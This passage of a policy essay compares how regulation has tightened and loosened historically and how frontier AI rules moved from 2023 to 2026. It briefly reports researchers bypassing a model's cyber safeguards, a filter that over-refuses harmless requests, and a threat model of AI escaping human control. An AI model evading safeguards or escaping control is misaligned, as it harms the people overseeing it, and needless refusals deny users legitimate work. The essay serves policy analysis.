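These 28 rules aren't a random sample. Harrington and colleagues could include a rule only if somebody had measured its cost afterward, and they suspect that economists are more eager to do this for permits and fees, which economists invented. Delay can also lower the measured cost, because an industry that protests a rule for several years may use that time to find cheaper methods than it had at the start.

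The comparison covers only what firms spend on complying. It leaves out discouraged investment and products that nobody developed, which is a larger gap for anyone worried about overshoot. Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law rested almost entirely on drugs that never reached the market, which a study of this kind would not count.

Later comparisons have mostly found the same tendency to overestimate total costs, but officials may also overestimate benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes 34 newer reviews by Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and his colleagues worked. Officials had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25 percent, underestimated them for 6, and got 6 about right.

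### Counting the word "shall"

The best-known measure of the amount of regulation comes from RegData, a database built at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. RegData counts five terms that usually signal an obligation or a ban ("shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited") in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of American federal agencies' rules. The count rose from about 400,000 in the 1970 edition to more than a million by the mid-2010s.

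This is good evidence that agencies add rules faster than they remove them, as the ratchet view predicts, but it doesn't show how strict those rules are. When the FCC lifted its ban on attaching outside devices to telephones and set technical standards instead, many requirements replaced one prohibition, so the count rose as the burden fell. When Congress raised the flying experience that new co-pilots need, the requirement became stricter but the count stayed the same, because only a number changed. The count also gives a duty to file a form in duplicate the same weight as a duty to prove that a drug works.

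Some of the most important changes never appear in the Code of Federal Regulations. The NIH issued its gene-splicing rules as guidelines for the scientists it funded, so a count of the Code's words would miss both the strict original rules and their later relaxation. It would also miss weaker enforcement, state laws and court settlements. Fewer words can also mean stricter rules. Giannetti (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, discusses critics who want simpler banking rules but think the largest banks should hold a few percentage points more capital.

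Even a perfect count of restrictions could rise while agencies eventually relaxed the rules on every technology. Suppose ten new technologies appear each year, and agencies write 100 restrictions for each and repeal half of them after ten years. From the eleventh year on, agencies add 1,000 restrictions a year and remove 500, so the total grows by 500 a year even though the rules on each technology start strict and later loosen. Testing the claim requires following the same technology over time.

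Estimating the total cost of regulation is even harder. *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2018) argues that existing estimates for the United States are invalid and that people should stop compiling them.

### What governments do after a crisis

The ratchet view also holds that each disaster makes rules stricter. *Policy Shock* (2017), the fullest study of this idea, contains ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the closing chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote an earlier complaint that the link between crises and regulation is so widely believed that it "remains virtually unexamined".

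Their book doesn't estimate how often the link holds, because they deliberately chose crises that had led to some change in regulation and asked what kind of change it was. Among the exceptions they name, mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy arguably produced no significant new regulation, and the 1990 American programme against acid rain arrived without a crisis.

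Stricter standards are also only one possible response. In *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk about the project, Wiener (2014) lists them alongside replacing officials, requiring more disclosure, raising penalties, reorganising agencies, paying for research and leaving more to private insurers. Some governments make only cosmetic changes. Wiener also suggests that a disaster may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people no longer expect it. If so, rules could keep tightening even as accidents became rarer, which would help explain the history of airline safety.

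According to Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), a crisis is more likely to produce significant change if the harm is severe, if it seems close to home, if similar crises keep happening, and if officials have already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. The 1962 drug law fits the last condition well. Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more, so someone who checks the rules two years after a disaster may mistake a slow response for none.

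In finance, crises also follow the loosening of rules. *Policy Shock* begins its analysis with the crisis, but *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps* cites a sample in which liberalisation came before about 70 percent of banking crises. That sample, like Dagher's ten booms and busts, leaves out liberalisations that were not followed by a crisis.

### Twelve histories side by side

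The table compares twelve histories from earlier sections. "Before" and "after" indicate whether the first rules came before or after major harm of the kind they were meant to prevent.

| Case | Kind of rule | First rules | At the start | Later direction | Main cause of later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones, US | Price and entry | After | Weak | Stricter, then looser | Monopoly, then cheaper technology |
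| Airline fares and routes, US | Price and entry | Before | Strict | Looser | Evidence from unregulated routes |
| Cable television, US | Price and entry | Before | Strict | Back and forth | Lobbying and evidence on prices |
| Gene splicing, US | Safety | Before | Strict | Looser | Evidence of safety |
| Road vehicles, Britain | Safety | After | Moderate | Back and forth | Lighter vehicles, then road deaths |
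| Nuclear power, US | Safety | Before | Weak | Stricter, then looser | Safety concerns, then demand for power |
| Steamboats, US | Safety | After | Weak | Stricter | Disasters |
| Leaded petrol, US | Safety | After | Weak | Stricter | Catalytic converters, then health evidence |
| Airliner safety, US | Safety | After | Weak | Mostly stricter | Crashes |
| Supersonic flight over land, US | Safety | Before | Strict | Looser (proposed) | Quieter flight and a presidential order |
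| Medicines, US | Safety | After | Weak | Stricter, then looser | Disasters, then patients and industry |
| Internet platforms, US | Safety | Before | Weak | Stricter | Lawsuits and state laws |

Two of the twelve cases fit the whole claim, including the part that rules loosen because experience shows the danger to be smaller than people feared. Gene splicing fits well, at least in hindsight. Airline fares fit if ruinous competition counts as the danger, though the airlines themselves had asked for the rules and many later went bankrupt. If the cases about price and entry rules are excluded, gene splicing is the only one of the remaining nine that fits.

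A weaker version of the claim, that strict rules loosen for any reason, also fits cable television for part of its history, and supersonic flight if the FAA completes its repeal. That makes four of the twelve cases, or two of the nine safety cases if price and entry rules are excluded. Six of those nine began with weak rules.

The proportions mean very little. Even if the nine safety cases were a random sample, finding one that fits would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to about 48 percent. But they are the cases that writers on regulation like to discuss. Adding car design and asbestos, where rules came late, would lower the share, while adding saccharin and food irradiation might raise it.

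The result also depends on which years each history covers. American medicines count as strict-then-looser if their history starts in 1962 instead of 1906, and so do British road vehicles if theirs runs from 1865 to 1896. A history of leaded petrol that ended in 1926 would fit the strict-then-looser pattern almost perfectly.

### When rules loosen

Rules seem more likely to loosen when evidence of safety is quick and cheap to gather, the rule includes a way to revise it, the people who would benefit are organised, and there has been no recent disaster. Even if each of these four conditions is treated as simply present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways, so a dozen cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. It is also easy to find common features after seeing which rules loosened.

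The case for quick evidence is the strongest because there is a clear reason it should matter. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an aircraft engine stops less than once in 50,000 hours, an airline needs about 150,000 engine hours without a stoppage. Fifty twin-engined aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in 150 days, so it isn't surprising that regulators could relax the rule that kept such aircraft within an hour of an airport.

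Reactor accidents are much harder to learn about this way. Hansen and Tickner mention a 1975 study that put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Confirming the lower probability would take 75,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or nearly 800 years with about 95 reactors. Harms that build up slowly, like those of leaded petrol, cause a similar problem.

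A procedure for revising rules seems to have helped with gene splicing. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into every precautionary decision, and Legal Planet notes that some rules provide a way out if compliance costs far more than expected. But a procedure also needs someone who wants to use it. The FCC left void rules in the Code despite reviewing its rules every two years.

Organised groups that stand to benefit supply the motive to loosen a rule. Molecular biologists wanted to get on with their experiments, AIDS patients wanted drugs, and MCI wanted AT&T's customers. American nuclear power had supporters for decades, but they achieved little until the president joined them. Boeing and the mid-sized banks were well organised, and Congress loosened rules for them shortly before two air crashes and three bank failures. The presence of such groups therefore helps predict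 whether a rule will loosen, but is little help in judging whether it should.

The absence of a fresh disaster is the least reliable of the four. No gene-splicing accident happened while the NIH was relaxing its rules, and Three Mile Island clearly made reactor rules harder to relax. But the United States then went more than forty years without a comparable reactor accident before it loosened those rules much. And the British Parliament abolished the speed limit for cars while thousands of people were dying on the roads each year.

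## How frontier AI rules have moved from 2023 to 2026

All AI rules are too new for us to know which of these historical paths they will follow. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, became a major subject of regulation only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then governments have tightened some rules and loosened others, sometimes within the same month. The table lists the main steps. It counts failed bills, including vetoed ones, as no change because they leave the law as it was.

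| Date | Step | Legal status | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–Apr 2023 | Italy blocks ChatGPT, then lets it return | Binding order | Tighter, then looser |
| Jul 2023 | China adopts its generative AI measures | Binding from August 2023 | Tighter, but looser than the draft |
| Oct 2023 | President Biden orders AI companies to report safety tests | Partly binding | Tighter |
| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law on high-risk AI | Binding, but later postponed | Tighter |
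| Aug 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Binding in stages | Tighter |
| Sep 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Proposal | No change |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Binding | Looser |
| Aug 2025 | Colorado postpones its law | Binding | Looser |
| Sep 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Binding from January 2026 | Tighter |
| Dec 2025 | Trump orders action against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies only | Aims at looser |
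| Dec 2025 | New York adopts the RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Tighter, but looser than the bill |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Trump orders a scheme for testing models before release | Voluntary | Slightly tighter |
| 12–30 Jun 2026 | The US restricts two Anthropic models, then frees them | Binding order | Tighter, then looser |
| Jul 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act | Binding | Mostly looser, with one new ban |
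| Aug 2026 | EU powers over general-purpose models begin | Binding | Tighter |

For each loosening, the useful questions are again who asked for it, what evidence they cited and whether the rule had yet taken effect.

### Italy and China in 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, published more information and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

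The order was fully in effect and OpenAI wanted the block lifted, but the evidence that mattered was a change in the product. The authority didn't decide that its concerns had been exaggerated. It was applying the GDPR, which stayed the same throughout, so this was more a dispute over compliance than a case of a strict rule being relaxed.

China's regulators softened their rules on generative AI before they took effect. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft measures that required companies to ensure that AI-generated content was accurate and to guarantee the truth of their training data. Companies would have had three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content so that it wouldn't do so again. The final measures, which took effect on 15 August, required only that companies take effective steps to improve accuracy. They dropped the three-month deadline and the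 draft's specific fines, and exempted research and tools not offered to the public, but they kept the political controls on content.

Companies and legal scholars criticised China's draft rules, and officials responsible for economic development joined the internet regulator in issuing the final version. If officials had enforced the draft's accuracy requirement literally, it would have been too strict even given what was known at the time, since engineers already knew that language models sometimes make things up. But regulators often publish a demanding draft to find out what companies can't do. Trimming the draft after consultation is weak evidence that governments overreact, because the strict version never took effect. China has also added requirements since then, including labels on AI-generated content from September 2025.

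### Europe delays some duties and starts enforcing others

The EU AI Act became stricter while legislators were writing it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts, the Parliament and member governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

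Most of the Act's other duties concern "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps guide surgery. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

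The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the main duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the delay is a year, to 2 August 2028. The official reasons are that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that many member states hadn't set up the authorities to supervise them. The regulation describes the resulting burden as heavier than expected, but doesn't suggest that high-risk systems have turned out to be safer than legislators thought.

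A delay can still be sensible without such evidence. In the earlier example, a rule costs 10 units a year and is expected to save 20. If companies have to guess what compliance means, the cost might rise to 25, and the rule would cause a net loss of 5 units a year until the standards arrived. Postponing it would then be right even though the danger hadn't changed. This argument depends on the standards arriving, and the regulation requires the Commission to ensure they do.

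Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that Brussels delayed the demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, without fixing them. She is right that most of those demands will still apply, but the delay also reduces how many systems they cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2026 would have had to comply under the old dates, but now it may not have to until its developer redesigns it. Developers update most software often, so the effect of this exemption depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

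A few changes did reduce the duties themselves. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. This duty had applied since February 2025, so changing it was the only major loosening that could draw on experience. The regulation cites companies' reports that the stricter version didn't suit all of them, and data on the burden for smaller firms. It also gives more companies access to the simpler procedures meant for small firms, and moves AI in machinery largely under the existing machinery law.

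From December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent (often called "nudifier" apps). The ban covers systems designed for the purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the developer hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Legislators were responding to evidence of harm, since these tools had spread widely after the original Act was written.

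The amendments didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that those rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from developers, test their models, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European rules on frontier AI therefore became tighter within days of a law that most people know as a relaxation.

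### State laws that shrank before they took effect

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, in August 2024. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models for their size, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

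Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement.

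SB 53 tightened the law that applied in California. People who see it as industry weakening a strong proposal are comparing it with SB 1047, which never became law. The incident reports SB 53 requires also provide evidence that a later legislature could use to tighten or relax the rules. Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 lacked such evidence in 2024.

New York also scaled back its RAISE Act before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and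 $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Colorado's law resembles the European rules on high-risk uses more than it does these two. Passed in May 2024, it required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing didn't discriminate. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it, and technology companies complained that it would be costly and unclear. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. As with Europe's delay, the arguments were about the burden of a rule that hadn't yet taken effect.

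### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies report to the government. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. Companies didn't have to get permission to train or release a model under the order. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it.

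President Trump revoked the order, which had been in force for less than fifteen months, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this. His administration argued that the order held back innovation and cited no new evidence that frontier models were safer than Biden's officials had thought. Like the reversals on net neutrality, this one followed an election. The Trump administration also declined to enforce a January 2025 rule that extended export controls to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the rule.

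Some of Biden's policy survived. Government scientists had begun testing new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the testing continued under Trump at the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's remained law. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the administration also sent Congress recommendations for a single federal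 approach.

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would limit the release of its new model, Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. The White House drafted an order inviting developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to a new model before its release. Trump cancelled the signing, which was planned for 21 May. According to Newsday, he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

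*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covers. Developers can let the government examine those models and help choose which trusted organisations get them first. The order rules out reading the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences.

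The change from 90 days to 30 loosened a draft, as China's changes did in 2023. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted only 14 days. They worried about product delays and about being unable to share models with allied governments that run their own safety tests, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody seems to have had evidence about how long a good test takes, which would have been the natural basis for the number. The signed order was still stricter than what came before it. After spending sixteen months removing AI rules, the administration created a review scheme because a model had shown a dangerous ability.

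### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to either version of a model it had released on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

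Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and took effect immediately. The order's text covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, which made the order much stricter in practice than on paper.

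The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow, that the flaws were minor, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

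The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, was still pending in Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

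On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

This loosening looks more like learning than most of the others, because the order was in effect and the evidence concerned the danger itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever help they lost when Fable 5 was blocked. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it refuses harmless requests more often. The company reports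 that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted and was bargaining with officials at the time. It promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for research and faster warnings about new ways around its safeguards. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public, so it had reason to settle. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he spoke of making sure that Fable was aligned with American interests and didn't say that the June order had been a mistake.

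If Anthropic's tests are right, the order overshot. Whether officials could have known this at the time depends on how quickly they could have run the same comparison. Trying the technique on older models takes days, so they could probably have done it before imposing a worldwide shutdown, or restricted the models while they checked and lifted the order sooner. Still, the order lasted only eighteen days, whereas American reactor rules took decades to loosen.

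The episode may also have led developers to treat government requests much like orders, since they had all just seen the government withdraw a rival's product without warning. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although no law required this.

### What the new Congress could pass

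Another executive order and an industry accord followed in September 2026. Neither is a statute, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. Lasting federal rules would have to come from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November.

The bills already before Congress include proposals to tighten AI rules and to loosen them. One from 2025, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Another, by the Republican Ted Cruz, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

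Many Democrats want stricter rules. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver them. The evidence for this mandate is mixed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that AI decided few votes outside local contests, though voters passed more than 30 measures restricting data centres. Part of the technology industry also wants legislation. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Chamber of Progress, a group that technology companies fund, has asked for federal safety standards. Companies that face different laws in California, New York and elsewhere may gain from a single federal standard, especially one that overrides state laws. Such a law could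 tighten the rules in most of the country while loosening them in the few states that acted first.

In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) describes a swing from a brief era of deregulation towards more oversight. On that reading, American AI policy has gone back and forth, and elections drove two of its main turns. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the new Congress, although a federal standard has become more likely.

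Any strict bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. According to early results reported by Hashim, the Democrats could have as many as 56 senators and 261 members of the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end most Senate debates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House if everyone voted. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass narrower rules aimed at the main concerns. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president would find harder to reject, as senators are already trying to do with online safety rules.

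## What the record predicts for frontier AI rules

A forecast about AI based on past cases is useful only if some future event would count against it. The table shows what each of the four accounts of regulation implies about three events that could plausibly happen by the mid-2030s. A "serious accident" is one in which a frontier model helps kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. "Tests" means the best available evidence about how dangerous the models are.

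| Account | After a serious accident | After several quiet years | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, then looser with experience | Rules tighten, then ease once tests show that developers have fixed the cause | Rules ease if tests improve and hold if they get worse | Little change unless the evidence has changed |
| Ratchet | Rules tighten and stay tight | Rules stay put or grow | New leaders leave the old rules in place |
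| Late and weak | The first demanding federal law arrives, after years of argument | Congress passes nothing demanding, even if tests get worse | Promises, but no demanding law |
| Industry influence and fading attention | A strict law passes quickly, and lobbying weakens it within about eight years | Rules ease even if tests get worse | Rules follow the interests of the winners' industry allies |

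The first account is wrong if officials loosen rules while test results are getting worse, or keep them for years while results improve. The ratchet account is wrong if rules adopted after an accident fall back to their earlier level. The late-and-weak account could be disproved soonest, because a single demanding federal law before any serious accident would count against it. The influence account is wrong if rules that the leading developers oppose survive several quiet years intact.

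These accounts all predict that rules will tighten after an accident, so an accident alone would do little to distinguish them. The state of the new law eight years later would be better evidence. If the ratchet account implies an 80 percent chance that the law is still at full strength by then, and the influence account implies 20 percent, finding it at full strength would multiply the odds of the ratchet account over the influence account by four.

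Congress changes hands in January 2027, and President Trump's term ends two years later. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. If a Democratic president takes office in 2029 and rewrites the AI orders within months, without new evidence, none of the four accounts would explain the change well, but party loyalty would, as it does for net neutrality.

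The earlier cases suggest that US executive orders on AI will probably keep changing direction with elections. Federal statutes will probably stay light until an accident or an alarming demonstration, then tighten quickly. Congress will then probably leave the new law mostly alone for roughly eight years, as it did with both of its recent financial laws. This rough forecast rests on a dozen hand-picked cases, so a demanding federal law in 2027 would be only mildly surprising.

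### Forecasts people have already made

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) argued that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would lead governments to restrict the whole field. The public would blame the company, and politicians would compete to condemn it. The restrictions on AI developers would range from approval procedures like those for new medicines to something like nuclear licensing. To the objection that Congress wouldn't sacrifice so much economic growth, lc replied that it had effectively done so with nuclear power.

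Several readers disagreed. Rob Bensinger thought that a disaster might slow AI down or speed it up, and that the title was worded too confidently. Another reader expected a large disaster to produce strong rules, but thought small disasters were more likely and doubted that they would have the same effect. A third pointed out that experts might argue for a year about whether an AI was responsible for the disaster.

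No such disaster has happened, so the forecast is untested. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because American reactor costs were rising well before Three Mile Island. The government also restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 in response to a research report, which suggests that officials may not need a disaster to act.

After President Biden's order on AI in October 2023, some people who worried about AI risk instead expected governments to regulate AI substantially by default, and thought hasty, badly designed rules were a greater danger than no rules. One version of this forecast gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible checks for deception by the most powerful models.

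The first part of this forecast has been fairly accurate. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted binding rules on frontier models without a disaster. But Biden's order, which was prominent evidence for the forecast, lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress still hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI. The worry about haste fits the June 2026 controls well but fits the state laws poorly, because legislators and governors spent months narrowing them. The forecast about deception has eight years left.

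The California report on frontier AI draws lessons from history more than it makes forecasts. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to show what can happen when companies control the evidence. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and manufacturers' own studies confirmed the link, but the companies paid for work that cast doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each packet. Weaker federal law also overrode stronger state efforts. Oil companies similarly told the public that the science of global warming was uncertain, even though their own forecasts were accurate.

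These examples support the late-and-weak and influence accounts, but they have the usual selection problem, since both harms were real and both industries hid what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. They also briefly cite regulation that worked, including building codes and seat belts.

In June 2025 they warned, as one of their lessons, that the opportunity to set good AI policy "may not remain open indefinitely". Eighteen months later that opportunity looks greater, because more states are regulating AI and the leading developers are asking for federal rules. The warning could still prove right, since an opportunity can grow for years before it ends.

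Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought by June 2026 that policy was overcorrecting. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the supposedly voluntary testing scheme in the 2 June executive order was a compulsory licensing system. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* had interpreted the same order as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate. CSIS was right about the order's text, but later events largely supported Ball's view. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

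Four days after Ball published, though, the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. If this was an overcorrection, officials reversed part of it quickly. Ball's deeper fear, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, is that society will lock itself into a bad arrangement. That would be a ratchet, and a few months of evidence can't show whether it will happen.

### Models that change within months

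The bacteria in the gene-splicing experiments were the same in 1979 as in 1975, so each reassuring result over those four years added to the earlier ones. But developers replace frontier models within months, and a study of one model may be of little use in judging the next.

To be 95 percent confident that a model causes a serious accident less than once in ten years of use, regulators need 3/0.1 = 30 years of accident-free use, by the earlier rule of thumb. If each model is current for six months, that takes sixty models, and the calculation works only if all sixty are equally dangerous. Regulators can learn about common failures much faster, because millions of people use each model.

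This difference mostly makes rules more likely to lag behind the technology. By the time legislators have good evidence about a model, developers have moved on to newer ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The history of steamboats gives reason for doubt, because Congress was just as slow after the technology had stopped changing. Fast change can also cause overshoot, since a restriction on this year's most capable model may still be in force after much better models have made that model's abilities commonplace.

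### A harm that nobody could learn from

Congress learned from the *Moselle* and passed better steamboat laws. If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, or nearly everyone, no legislature would be left to learn from it. Waiting for an accident before tightening the rules, as governments did with boilers and cars, can't work for that harm.

It also makes the inequality *pH* > *C* hard to apply. If the possible harm in the earlier example is a million units instead of 200, the break-even chance of danger falls from 5 percent to 1 in 100,000. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below that. Someone who accepts the million-unit figure can therefore justify almost any rule, and no number of years without harm will refute the argument.

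A government that took this seriously would be more likely to set rules that look too strict in hindsight, because it would act before it had much evidence and would have trouble finding evidence that justified relaxing them. But legislators have rarely acted firmly on harms that nobody had seen, so the rules may come late instead. Less capable models may also cause smaller accidents first, which people could learn from.

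People disagree widely about how much caution this calls for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that would take many years of slower development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

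### Competition between countries and companies

A country that restricts its AI developers may fall behind one that doesn't. Trump cancelled the signing of a testing order in May 2026, citing America's lead over China. Such competition makes late and weak rules more likely, and it can lead governments to loosen rules without any evidence about danger, as it did with Europe's bank capital rules.

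Competition can also expose a rule that is too strict. French and German carmakers showed the British what they were losing under the Red Flag Act. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that competition with China is no longer enough to stop American politicians from restricting AI, because the American lead is large. Lifland agrees that the US leads but thinks its lead is far shorter than the slowdown needed for safety, so he wants an international agreement.

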